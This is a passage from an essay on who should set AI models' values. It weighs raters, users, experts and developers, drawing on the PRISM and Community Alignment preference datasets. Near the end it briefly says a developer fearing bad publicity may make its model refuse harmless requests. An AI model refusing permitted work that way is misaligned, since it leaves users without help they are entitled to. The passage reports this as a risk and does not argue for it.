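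The survey probably overstates the spread in people's scores, because each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices. If people answered at random, their scores would also average near the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, and about a third would be more than 0.15 away from it. But random answers cannot explain the difference between people and models. All 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards secular and individualistic answers in English, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

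Whoever writes the answers has some of the power that people usually attribute to the raters, because even a perfectly representative group of raters can only choose from the answers it sees. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one that expressed traditional values. A rater who wanted religious comfort would usually have had to pick the least unsuitable secular answer, which would have been recorded as a preference. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

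Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. In PRISM, only one person rated each prompt. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, which helps researchers tell a difference in values from a misreading. But the annotators had completed training and worked for an hourly wage, so they represent users' backgrounds better than users' reasons for asking.

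### Knowledge, consequences and responsibility

People who favour experts can argue that knowledge gives authority. A pharmacist is right about a dose however many users disagree. PRISM participants seem to accept something like this, since they widely agreed that factual answers matter. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values. Scores on that question averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100 and varied widely.

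A pharmacist cannot determine from professional knowledge alone whether two more months of life are worth constant nausea. When 25 physicians judged cases of conflicting values, they often disagreed with one another. People without professional training can also have relevant knowledge. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's circumstances may affect their standing to define harm. For example, someone who regularly receives racist messages may recognize an insult that a trained rater has never heard.

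Users have a different claim, based on having to live with the results. A patient who will have to put up with the nausea should have more say over that choice than a rater who will never meet the patient. Kirk and colleagues treat taking part in decisions about AI as partly a matter of justice, so on their view it has value even if it doesn't make a model's predictions more accurate. They also admit that rating is a limited form of participation. Raters don't usually share in the profits, and a company can ask for people's views without acting on them.

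This claim has limits because answers also affect people other than the user. Someone who asks for a fake review of a rival's restaurant will be pleased with a convincing one, but the rival never sees the conversation and cannot rate it. Food tests offer little guidance here because food rarely harms people who don't eat it. OpenAI's Spec asks models to consider the circumstances of everyone affected, but it leaves the model to judge what those people would say.

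Developers can claim the authority to decide because they are held responsible for harm. Regulators can demand a company's records and courts can order it to pay, but nobody can hold thousands of anonymous raters responsible for a bad model. It would be unreasonable to require a company to train its model on whatever users like and then blame it when the model helps people write fake reviews. Developers therefore have a good reason to set limits that users cannot remove.

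The developer has much less reason to choose between short and long answers than to set limits, and its own interests can distort the limits it sets. In March 2026, OpenAI listed maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals behind its Model Spec, alongside preventing serious harm. A company that fears bad publicity may refuse harmless requests, and one that needs revenue may permit too much.

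A developer can also ask people like those an answer would affect. If landlords use a chatbot to write to tenants about unpaid rent, the developer could show some of the letters to tenants and ask what they think the letters require of them. Tenants shouldn't have a veto, because a landlord may lawfully send a letter that no tenant would like. But their responses could show that a letter the landlord gave a thumbs-up leads people to believe they must leave at once when they have a right to stay, and a housing lawyer could confirm the error.
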